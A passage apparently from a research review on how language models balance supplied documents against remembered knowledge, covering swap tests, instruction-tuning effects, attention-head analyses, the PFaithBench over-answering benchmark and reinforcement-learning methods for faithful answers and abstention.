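The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the passage nor the original answer. When a passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", for example, T5 answered "the oiled bird" rather than "Chile" or the correct "The Crazy Chicken". In a sample of 40 such answers, almost half contained something that was not in the passage. The swaps themselves may have caused some of these answers, since human graders found 84% of the swapped passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

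Training on swapped passages nearly eliminated the problem. When the researchers added swapped copies amounting to a quarter of the training set, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. With the original passages, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on new questions with new answers but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on training questions. However, this T5 only answered short factual questions, while a general assistant learns from a much more varied set of examples.

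### A rise and fall during tuning

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, measured reliance on the document repeatedly while they instruction-tuned a model. They used three pre-trained models with about seven billion parameters each (Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral) and three general collections of instructions (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). For the measurements, they built three tests in which the prompt contradicts what the model remembers:

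- biographies of 500 real people, with names and achievements swapped
- 400 questions about passages that describe invented world events, with the answers at varying positions
- famous sayings to which the model must give a different ending, such as "heavy" for "Absence makes the heart grow"

When Llama 2 was trained on TULU, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 30% to 60% early in training and then fell to around 35%. On the invented events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining, and on the sayings it rose from 40% to 70%. The same rise and fall appeared with the other models and collections. Telling the model to prioritize the document did not prevent the fall.

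Meanwhile, the average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising. One of these was SQuAD, whose passages agree with the facts, so a model can score well on it by reading the passage, recalling the answer from memory, or both.

The peak often came well before the model had seen every example once, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation. At 35%, Llama 2 had lost most of its gain but still followed the prompt slightly more often than before tuning.

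### Examples whose answers the model already knows

Goyal and colleagues attribute the decline to training examples that include a document but don't require it. They compare a passage stating that Emmy loved playing the violin with one stating that Einstein did, each paired with a question about which instrument the person played. The model needs the passage to answer the question about Emmy, but it may already know the answer about Einstein.

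They tested this explanation on Llama 2 by removing different examples from Alpaca:

1. They removed the 5% of examples that named countries or capitals, then tested the model on passages with false capitals. Reliance on the passage still declined, so the model had not simply memorised those facts during tuning.
2. They kept only the examples that came with a supplied text, about 30% of the total. The decline remained, so a shortage of such examples could not be the whole cause. Training on SQuAD, where every question has a passage, led to the same decline.
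3. They removed the quarter of examples whose responses the model could predict best without the supplied text. Now reliance barely declined, and with the same filter on SQuAD it did not decline at all.

The third result is evidence of causation, because the researchers changed the training data and the curve changed with it. The filter also lowered the benchmark scores, and it needs data that stores the question and the document separately, which many collections don't do.

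The cross-entropy loss explains why the decline comes late. If the model gives the correct word a probability p, the loss pushes that word's score up in proportion to 1 − p. In an invented example, "violin" starts with a probability of 0.02 for Emmy and 0.60 for Einstein. The values of 1 − p are 0.98 and 0.40, so Emmy's example has more influence, and the model learns to use passages. Once the probabilities have reached 0.97 and 0.85, the values are 0.03 and 0.15. Einstein's example now has five times as much influence as Emmy's, and the model can lower its loss there by recalling the fact.

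Recall takes weight away from the document because attention weights add up to 1. Goyal and colleagues prove this for a transformer with one layer and an input of three tokens, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". Here "Bangkok" plays the part of the document and the other two form the question. The score of each possible answer is a weighted sum:

score = a₁ · v(Bangkok) + a₂ · v(Thailand) + a₃ · v(capital),

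where the a's are attention weights and v is what each token contributes to that answer. If the model learned Thailand's capital in pre-training, v(Thailand) already favours "Bangkok". In the proof, the first training step moves attention towards the document and the second moves it back towards the country.

The proof assumes that at least half of the examples require the document, and that training changes only the attention weights. If the other weights can change too, the model also memorises new facts, so examples that required the document stop requiring it.

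The analysis covers two steps in a one-layer model, a much simpler setting than tuning Llama 2. The researchers found that Llama's average attention to the document rose and then fell during tuning on Alpaca, but they make no causal claim about this. In a deep network, the vectors of later tokens already contain information from the document, so the attention weights no longer separate the two sources.

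Swapped passages helped less here than they had with T5. Adding them to Alpaca, at 10% of its size, improved results on the altered biographies but not on the sayings. SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%, probably because training on swapped passages rewards the model for avoiding the true answer, which is the right answer on SQuAD. In TULU, where swapped passages made up only 1%, they changed little. Training only the weights that control attention helped with the invented events, but not with the biographies or sayings.

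### What the chat format adds

Instruction tuning also teaches a model the chat format, in which special markers show whether the user or the assistant wrote each part of the text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* that models learn to give less weight to text marked as the user's, including any document the user supplies.

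Researchers hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long irrelevant text and asked eight models to find it. They tested each model, ranging from 7 to 27 billion parameters, before and after its developer's instruction tuning. Most tuned models did worse than their pre-trained versions when the prompt had chat markers. Without the markers, the tuned models' errors fell sharply, so tuning had not destroyed their ability to find the sentence. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, for example, recovered 92.1% of the sentence's keywords with the markers and 95.8% without them.

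A hidden sentence about a sandwich hardly conflicts with any well-known fact. This decline is therefore broader than the one in the swap tests, and stronger recall of facts cannot fully explain it.

The researchers picked the attention head in a middle layer that attended most to the user's text. With the markers, its attention to that text fell in every model. Because this was only a correlation, they also reduced the attention that such heads gave to everything except the user's text. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 then recovered 93.8% of the keywords, regaining a little under half of what it had lost. On DROP, which requires counting or calculating with facts from a passage, its score fell from 46.2 to 45.8.

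Their remedy resembles the control tokens from the dialogue studies. They use a small tuned model to measure the share of attention that goes from each training response to the user's messages. If the share exceeds 60%, they add a marker to the user's message. Only 10% of the responses in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM passed this threshold. After training, the user can add the marker to any request that depends on a supplied text.

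The table shows the results for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. MT-Bench is a test of general helpfulness that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

| Training data | Keywords found, ordinary | Keywords found, with marker | MT-Bench, ordinary | MT-Bench, with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 34% | 70% | 6.49 | 5.74 |
| UltraChat | 99% | 97% | 5.71 | 5.81 |
| WizardLM | 74% | 93% | 5.78 | 6.23 |

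On SQuAD, the marker raised this model's score by 0.2 to 2.3 points. The drop on MT-Bench after training on ShareGPT is substantial, but Wang, Bai and colleagues added the marker to every test request, including those that don't depend on a supplied text. They also suggest that the marker becomes associated with the style of the few examples that carry it, which would hurt most with ShareGPT, where such examples are rarest.

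### Terse falsehoods and coherent ones

Unlike the two studies above, *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares how base and tuned models treat different kinds of false document. It tested small models from three families. In the terse version, the prompt stated that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeated the sentence up to the missing last word. In the coherent version, a short passage added that Messi had been drafted into the NBA and was celebrated for his play on the court. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model followed the false statement.

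| Model | Terse, base | Terse, tuned | Coherent, base | Coherent, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.65 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.87 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Pandere and colleagues interpret the tuned models' behaviour as scepticism towards unsupported claims. On that view, instruction tuning improved the models' judgement, because they were right that Messi plays football. But this scepticism offers little protection against a well-written falsehood, and it could make a model reject a true but short update.

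With these prompts, the base models may simply have copied the word "basketball" without relying on the statement as evidence. A base model continues text, and the most natural way to continue a sentence that has just appeared is to repeat it. Some tuned models also avoided both answers. Gemma gave neither on 48 of 870 prompts, up from 0 before tuning.

The coherent passages also differed from the others in repeating the false answer three to five times and ending with an explicit question. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that repeating a contradictory passage helped models answer from it about as much as, or more than, adding an explanation did. The high rates in the last two columns may therefore be due as much to repetition as to the quality of the evidence.

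These prompts had no chat markers, so the chat format cannot explain the tuned models' lower rates. The result does not carry over to much larger models in ordinary use. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98% to 99% of the time. Without the sentence, they had answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer for the sentence to contradict. But the rates were just as high for the most famous third of the facts.

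### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

Each token in a transformer has a vector that every layer adds to. Attention heads add information from other positions, including those in the document. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, and earlier research links them to the recall of stored facts. Information from the document and facts recalled from memory therefore compete within the same vector.

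Pandere and colleagues looked for the attention heads that decide whether the model answers from the document or from memory. They used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each head's output would shift the model between the two answers. Because this ranking is only approximate, they then switched off the five heads that most favoured the document, replacing each head's output with its average. In the base models, the share of prompts on which the model followed the document's false statement fell by 0.83 for Gemma, 0.41 for Qwen and 0.31 for Llama. Switching off five random heads from the same part of the network barely changed this share on average. This is causal evidence that the selected heads carry the document's answer into the output, at least for terse statements with one-word answers.

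Switching off the five heads that most favoured memory had a smaller effect, raising the share by 0.04 to 0.25 across the base and tuned models. This may be because much of the remembered answer reaches the output through the feed-forward layers.

Tuning seems to have adjusted these heads without replacing them. Eight or nine of the ten most influential heads in each base model were also among the top ten in its tuned version. Because the same heads still control the behaviour, a method that works by adjusting them in a base model may also work after tuning. But the division into two kinds is a simplification. Li, Chen and Tong found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that highly influential heads often promote the document's answer and the remembered one at the same time.

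In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied a chat version of Llama 2 using human-labelled replies, some of which contained statements that the supplied documents did not support. For every token the model generated, they calculated one score for its use of the documents and another for its use of knowledge recalled from memory.

The external context score measures how much each attention head uses the document. It is the cosine similarity between the vector of the generated token and the average last-layer vector of the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

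The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction. The researchers convert the running vector into word probabilities just before and after the layer, as if the network ended there. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, the same measure AdaCAD uses to set its weight.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average document score in the faithful replies than in the others. The heads whose scores differed most tended to be copying heads, which pass on the identity of the tokens they attend to, though the correlation was moderate (0.41). The feed-forward scores in the later layers were higher when the reply contained unsupported content.

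All of these are correlations, and both scores are indirect. A reply can resemble the document without drawing on it, and a feed-forward layer can change the prediction for reasons other than recalling a fact.

The researchers also added noise to the attention of the copying heads and amplified the late feed-forward layers. Each change raised the model's loss on faithful replies more than the same change did elsewhere, so those parts affect how well the model predicts a faithful reply. Because the researchers measured the loss only on faithful replies, the result does not establish that those parts malfunctioned in the unfaithful ones.

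A further analysis suggested that the copying heads usually attended to the right part of the document and that the model lost the information later. If so, increasing attention to the document would often not help.

ReDeEP detects unfaithful replies by adding up the feed-forward scores and subtracting the document scores, with weights fitted to labelled data. Researchers often compare such detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. On one dataset, ReDeEP reached an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.729 for the best competing method. On a second dataset, the figures were 0.795 and 0.711.

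The same team used the detector to correct the model during generation. Whenever the score passed a threshold, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late feed-forward layers. GPT-4o rated the resulting replies as more truthful than those generated without the correction. This is more direct evidence of cause than the loss measurements, although it relies on another language model's ratings.

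### Preference training on conflicting documents

Instead of adjusting heads while the model writes, developers can train it to prefer the document's answer. Context-DPO does this with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of answers. For a document with an altered fact, the preferred answer y⁺ follows the document and the rejected answer y⁻ repeats what the model remembers. The loss is

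−log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log (π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] ).

π is the probability that the model gives a given answer when it has the question and the document, and π₀ is the same probability before this training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in preference.

Suppose the passage names Taiwan, but the model initially gives "Taiwan" a probability of 0.2 and "Germany" 0.6. If training swaps these probabilities, the ratio of new to initial probability is 3 for "Taiwan" and 1/3 for "Germany". With β at 1 and natural logarithms, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11. Like MixCL's loss, this one directly penalises the rejected answer, here "Germany".

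*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a line of research that aims for trust in the document "when warranted". If the document's answer is preferred in every training pair, the model has no examples that teach it when not to trust the document. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes training on ConFiQA, a dataset of altered passages, also to shift the model from memory to the document. The 14-point drop on SQuAD that Goyal and colleagues found suggests a risk in training on such data, though they used ordinary fine-tuning, and preference training may behave differently.

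### When overruling the document is an error

The swap test counts "Germany" as a failure because the answer doesn't come from the document, even though it is true. Whether that matters depends first on what the user asked for. Users with a question about history usually want the true answer, but when they want to know what a contract or a patient's notes contain, they need the document's answer even if it is wrong.

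Models can follow instructions about whether to answer from the document or from memory, but to very different degrees. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models in the study to answer only from the document, they almost always gave its false answer. The table shows how often they did so for famous facts under three other conditions. In the second condition, the model first answered the question itself, then received a new message that presented the false statement as a source that disagreed.

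| Model | False statement alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 39.4% |

Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini could evidently produce the remembered answer, but by default they answered from the document. The last column is based on only about 33 questions per model. DeepSeek's rate in the second column is lower partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in a quarter of cases in that condition.

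These were single sentences that stated the answer outright. Sun, Bai and Dredze used whole passages. They first established the model's own answer to a question, then gave it a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For instance, a model might answer that boulders from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible alternative is that the gravity of Mars made them, and an absurd one is that a dance party did. GPT-5.2 made errors in both directions.

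When the task was to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed. When the task was to answer only from memory, it was 89.2% accurate with passages that agreed, 71.8% with absurd ones and 33.7% with plausible ones.

The last figure means that GPT-5.2 failed to follow the instruction to ignore the passage in two thirds of cases, but not that it accepted a falsehood each time. The plausible passages came from datasets in which a question has more than one acceptable answer, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the model's earlier belief. In some cases, the model may therefore have switched to an answer that was just as good.

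How absurd the document is should also affect whether a model follows it. One of Longpre and colleagues' swaps produced a passage in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven, and a careful reader would suspect an error. Their T5 model responded somewhat like this reader. When they replaced a number or date with a name, it still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data. But misleading documents are usually plausible and contain no such sign of error.

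A model might also give more weight to its memory when that memory is reliable. Llama 4 Maverick did so to some extent. In a version of the test where the prompt included the model's earlier answer, it accepted the false statement in 83% of cases when its earlier answer was wrong and 57% when its earlier answer was right. The other models showed much smaller differences.

However, familiarity is a poor guide when a fact has changed, as with the number of World Cups Argentina has won. Jeripity Venkata's questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, so they don't test this case.

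It is also unclear whether greater exposure always makes a model harder to persuade. Most studies can only estimate how firmly a model holds an answer, but *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports an experiment that controlled this directly. In that experiment, the model gave up a rule more easily in response to evidence when it had had more exposure to that rule, the opposite of what earlier work suggested.

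Overruling the document is clearly an error when a language model grades other models' answers. Sun, Bai and Dredze asked GPT-4o to check answers against a reference. One question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home. The supplied passage recommended motor oil and sandpaper, the reference answer was "Yes", and the model under test repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was harmful, although its task was only to compare the answer with the reference. On 50 examples, its agreement with human graders had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. Such a grader can penalise a model for following a false document.

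If the user has not said which source to trust, a model can report the disagreement: "The passage names Taiwan, but the United States declared war on Germany." The second half is not supported by the passage, but the reader can see where each claim comes from and check it. Sun, Bai and Dredze tested this by supplying two conflicting passages and requiring the model to acknowledge both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was absurd. Simpler tests have no separate category for such replies. Goyal and colleagues, for instance, checked only whether each answer appeared in the output, so a reply that named both countries would count as following both the document and memory.

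## The same question with and without the evidence

The swap tests always left some answer in the document, so the model had something to copy. If the document contains no answer, a model that relies only on the document should abstain. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. In their benchmark, PFaithBench, each question appears twice, once with a document that answers it and once with a nearly identical document that doesn't.

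The researchers call the first document sufficient and the second insufficient. They cite *Sufficient Context*, a 2025 paper by Joren and colleagues on retrieval-augmented generation, for two possible errors. A model may make up an answer when the document is insufficient, or decline to answer when it is sufficient.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, give a formal version of the distinction. Let E(q) be the smallest set of facts needed to answer question q, and K(q) the content of the supplied documents. The question is answerable if

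E(q) ⊆ K(q).

A document on the right subject is therefore insufficient if it lacks one necessary fact. In PFaithBench, a false document can be sufficient, as long as it states an answer.

Earlier benchmarks usually tested answering on one set of questions and abstaining on another. If a model did worse on the second set, those questions might just have been harder. Asking the same question with and without the evidence rules out that explanation.

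### One question, two documents

One PFaithBench question asks in what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient document is a paragraph about private schooling that mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient document omits "in Massachusetts in 1852" but is otherwise identical. It still includes a list of Supreme Court cases from 1923 to 1976, so the model sees several years that it could wrongly copy.

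A separate language model labels each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. Zhang and colleagues use the labels to calculate these rates:

- Over-answering is the share of insufficient documents for which the model gives any answer, right or wrong.
- Leakage is the share of insufficient documents for which it gives the reference answer, presumably from memory.
- Over-abstention is the share of sufficient documents for which it abstains.
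- Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which it answers with the sufficient document and abstains with the insufficient one.
- Strict accuracy is the same, except that the answer must also be correct.

Some invented replies to the Massachusetts question show how the rates differ:

| Reply with the date in the document | Reply without it | What the pair counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 | I don't know | Both accuracies |
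| 1925 | I don't know | Decision accuracy only |
| 1852 | 1852 | Over-answering and leakage |
| 1852 | 1925 | Over-answering |
| I don't know | I don't know | Over-abstention |

The benchmark has 3,344 pairs. For 1,000 of them, the question requires facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the researchers replaced one of those passages with an irrelevant one. For another 762, taken from SQuAD, a language model rewrote the single passage to remove the answer. The rest come from ConFiQA, the dataset published with Context-DPO, and each ConFiQA question has a true passage and an altered one. The researchers made 791 pairs from the true passages and 791 from the altered ones, again by removing the answer. Two postgraduate students checked the rewritten passages and rejected more than a fifth of them, so the answer was gone from most of those that remained.

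One of the altered passages gives the singer Camila Cabello's native language as Catalan. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, generated a comment that this was odd for someone born in Havana but correctly answered "Catalan". When the sentence about her language was missing, the model answered "Spanish" on the grounds that people in Cuba speak Spanish.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as leakage, but their formula doesn't count it because the reference answer for that pair is "Catalan". The published leakage rates therefore miss most remembered answers on the altered pairs. The example is less clear-cut than the Massachusetts one, because the passage mentions Havana and a reader who knew that Cubans speak Spanish might make the same inference. The inference is an error here because the instructions allowed only the supplied text.

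### Most models answer anyway

The study reports results for 27 different models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. It gives the total as 39 because it counts 12 Qwen models twice, once with their reasoning mode on and once with it off. All the models have publicly available weights, and the study does not include the leading commercial models.

Zhang and colleagues instructed every model to answer only from the supplied text, not to guess, and to reply "I don't know" if the text was insufficient. By their published averages, 34 of the 39 still over-answered more often than they over-abstained (the paper's text gives 35). The table shows a selection, in percent:

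| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Decision accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.32 | 8.63 | 74.73 | 64.38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 32.13 | 5.58 | 62.91 | 52.52 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 23.00 | 7.49 | 69.85 | 57.59 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.85 | 6.39 | 66.28 | 55.18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.56 | 2.12 | 41.72 | 33.76 |
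| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 32.56 | 7.74 | 60.65 | 49.52 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.73 | 8.70 | 45.15 | 33.43 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 12.23 | 48.38 | 41.72 | 32.39 |

The model in the first row had the best result of all 39, but it handled only about two thirds of the pairs fully correctly. A low over-answering rate is not enough. Olmo 3 rarely answered without evidence, but it also abstained on nearly half of the documents that contained the answer.

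Some drop in strict accuracy is inevitable, because a model can't get more pairs right than it gets right on either half. If success on the two halves were unrelated, strict accuracy would equal the product of the two success rates. On the SQuAD pairs, Gemma 4 answered correctly with 94.1% of the sufficient documents and abstained with 80.1% of the insufficient ones. The product is about 75%, and its actual strict accuracy was 75.3%. For every model in the table, strict accuracy on these pairs is within about one percentage point of the product. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless take the low strict accuracy as a sign that doing well on each kind of document separately doesn't carry over to pairs.

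A model that finds the answer when the document contains it is therefore hardly more or less likely to notice when the answer is missing. The pairwise scores add little to the two separate rates, and the main benefit of the pairs is that both rates are measured on the same questions.

### When reasoning makes it worse

Turning on reasoning mode raised over-answering in 10 of the 12 Qwen models. In Qwen3.6-27B, the rate doubled, while correct answers with sufficient documents rose only from 78.5% to 81.4%. The two smallest Qwen3 models over-answered about 84% of the time with reasoning on. Of the two exceptions, Qwen3.5-2B barely changed and Qwen3.5-9B improved greatly. The study doesn't explain that improvement, and model size can't be the whole reason, since the 4B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5 both got much worse.

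The comparison shows the effect of the special mode that Qwen's developers trained. It doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning, because the prompt asked all the models to reason step by step before answering.

A likely cause of over-answering is reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 on average, which is more than an abstention scores, so a model trained this way should learn to guess. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it by comparing models with different training histories.

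Remembered answers account for some of the errors. Averaged by model family, leakage made up between 15% and 41% of over-answering, and in most families it rose with model size. These figures leave out answers like "Spanish" for Cabello, but they include lucky guesses, which are easy to make when a question asks which of two films came out first.

The altered ConFiQA passages also increased the opposite error. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, abstained on 13.9% of true documents that contained the answer and on 45.8% of altered ones. Gemma 4's strict accuracy fell from 70.7% to 34.8%. So a model sometimes abstains or answers wrongly even when the document is clear, probably because the document conflicts with what the model learned in training.

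### The same model abstaining every time

Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters answered almost half of the questions whose evidence was missing. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of the same model, which answered 83.7% of factual questions correctly when given no document and allowed to use its own knowledge. But it abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from them. Random paragraphs, by contrast, had made almost no difference to the ELI5 system.

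Fasolino concludes that the model always follows the instruction and that the document replaces its remembered knowledge, but PFaithBench shows that this can't be true in general. The 147 runs also cover only 37 different questions, so the model could still answer a few percent of such questions without evidence.

The prompts may explain part of the difference. Fasolino told the model that it was a fact-checking assistant, put "ONLY" in capitals, and asked for the phrase "Not enough information" when the passages were insufficient. The PFaithBench prompt also restricted the model to the text and supplied a phrase for abstaining, so permission to abstain can't explain the difference. But under that prompt the model had to reason step by step first, which lets a model construct an answer from hints. In the Cabello example, Llama 3.3 inferred Spanish from Havana in its written reasoning.

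The documents probably matter more. A passage about an unrelated subject obviously doesn't answer the question. The PFaithBench passages are about the right person or event but lack one detail, so the model has to detect that the detail is missing. A search system picks passages that resemble the question, so its failures will more often look like those in PFaithBench.

The two studies also scored abstention differently. Fasolino searched the replies for phrases such as "not provided" and "unclear" before checking whether the answer was correct, so a reply that began "The context is unclear" and then named the right city would count as an abstention, whereas the PFaithBench judge would count it as an answer. PFaithBench also used a temperature of 1.0, which makes a model choose less likely words more often than at Fasolino's 0.1.

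To find out which of these differences matters, someone would have to run both prompts with both kinds of document on one model and score every reply the same way. Until then, abstaining on irrelevant passages is weak evidence that a model will abstain when a relevant passage lacks the answer.

### Training a model on both documents

Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach models when to abstain. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies, and a program gives each one a reward r. The advantage of reply i is

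Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes the words of replies with a positive advantage more likely and those of replies with a negative advantage less likely. The rewards in this study were:

| Reply | Sufficient document | Insufficient document |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| Abstention | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the model writes four replies to the Massachusetts question without the date, and one abstains. The rewards are −1, −1, −1 and +1, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The abstention gets an advantage of 1.73, and the other replies get −0.58 each. If all four replies named a year, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the example.

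The researchers first tested what happens when answerable and unanswerable training questions come from different datasets. That is an easy mistake to make, since most datasets contain only one kind. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, in percent:

| Training examples | Several passages: over-answering | Several passages: over-abstention | One passage: over-answering | One passage: over-abstention |
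|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Answerable with several passages, unanswerable with one | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Answerable with one passage, unanswerable with several | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both documents for each question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

In the second and third rows, the model learned to recognise the dataset instead of checking whether the passages contained the answer. The cue might be as simple as the number of passages. Results on ConFiQA, which was not in the training data, fit this idea. The model from the third row, which had learned to answer when there was one passage, answered 83.2% of the ConFiQA questions when the answer had been removed from the true passage.

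An ordinary test could easily miss this fault. If the test used the same two sources as the training data, the model in the second row would choose correctly between answering and abstaining about 98% of the time.

Other models relied less on the shortcut. When Qwen3-4B was trained on the same data as the model in the second row, it over-abstained on 26.5% of single-passage questions, compared with 61.7% for that model. Qwen3-4B still had its best strict accuracy when trained on both documents for each question.

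The second experiment varied the share of answerable examples. These are averages over the four parts of PFaithBench for the same Llama model:

| Answerable share of training data | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Leakage | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 3.1% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 3.4% | 62.2% |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 48.8% |
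| 100% | 99.6% | 0% | 24.3% | 0.3% |

With only answerable examples, the model almost completely stopped abstaining. This shows that training on questions with good documents can cause over-answering, even when the reward depends on reading those documents correctly. Between 25% and 50%, however, both errors fell slightly, so reducing one doesn't always increase the other. A reward that penalized wrong answers as heavily as mistaken abstentions produced a similar pattern.

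Training had little effect on general ability. Llama's score on a set of math problems rose from 33.4% to 38.0% after training on both documents, while Qwen3-4B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 34.9% to 31.0%. The best proportion for a real assistant depends on how often users' documents lack the answer and on which error does more harm, so it may not be one half.

### Rewards for supported reasoning

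A model can reach the right answer through reasoning that its documents don't support. Two methods from 2026, both called FaithRL, address this by rewarding individual steps.

In the version by Gui and colleagues, the reward for the final answer depends on how the model performed before training. If x₀ was its rate of correct replies and y₀ its rate of wrong answers, the rewards are:

- +y₀ for a correct answer, or for abstaining when the evidence is missing
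- 0 for abstaining when the evidence is there
- −x₀ for a wrong answer, or for any answer when the evidence is missing

Take a model that can tell that the evidence is present but is unsure of the answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p·y₀ − (1 − p)·x₀ on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering is worthwhile only if

p > x₀ / (x₀ + y₀).

Before training, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters was right on 54.1% and wrong on 32.8% of questions from MuSiQue, the dataset used for training. Its certainty threshold would be 62%. The threshold is higher for models that already perform better, so it would be 78% for a Qwen2.5 model that was right on 59.2% and wrong on 16.3%.

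The second part of the method checks each reasoning step against the evidence. The model learns only from supported steps when a reply has a positive advantage, and is penalized only for unsupported steps when the advantage is negative, so a sound first step isn't penalized for a later mistake. During training of the Qwen model, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO produced no meaningful improvement.

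Gui and colleagues compared their method with several others on three sets of questions that combine facts from different documents. Each set included questions with a necessary document missing. TruthRL, from 2025, adds a separate reward level to encourage abstention when the model is uncertain. KnowRL and FSPO, from the same year, reward factual accuracy in the reasoning. The table gives averages, with justified abstentions counted as correct:

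| Method | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong | Qwen, correct | Qwen, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| TruthRL | 81.2% | 13.1% | 82.2% | 9.3% |
| KnowRL | 78.7% | 17.7% | 75.8% | 20.1% |
| FSPO | 73.0% | 11.8% | 66.0% | 18.3% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The paper's main measure is a combined score, on which FaithRL leads TruthRL by 9.8 points for Llama and 8.5 for Qwen. That score equals the correct rate minus x₀/y₀ times the wrong rate, which is also what the FaithRL reward maximises, so the comparison favours FaithRL. Comparing the correct and wrong rates separately is fairer, and FaithRL then has a smaller but real advantage over TruthRL, mostly because it gives fewer wrong answers.

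Both parts of the method contributed. Qwen got 79.8% correct and 8.8% wrong with the new reward alone, and 77.8% correct and 12.0% wrong with only the step checks. Training took 13.7% more GPU time than ordinary GRPO. The greater obstacle is that the method needs questions for which people have already marked the necessary evidence.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied small reasoning models in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered questions about news articles, the articles supported 67.4% of its final answers, but they supported every sentence of its reasoning in only 6.0% of cases. Some of those sentences were harmless transitions, but among the sentences that mattered for the answer, full support was still only 39.1%.

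During ordinary GRPO training, this model's answers became more faithful while its reasoning became less so. Rewarding the final answer also reinforces any false steps before it. To test whether such steps do harm, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write five new questions about them for each example, and kept the one that caused the most errors. The model got 59.5% of these wrong, which is close to a worst case because only the hardest questions were kept.

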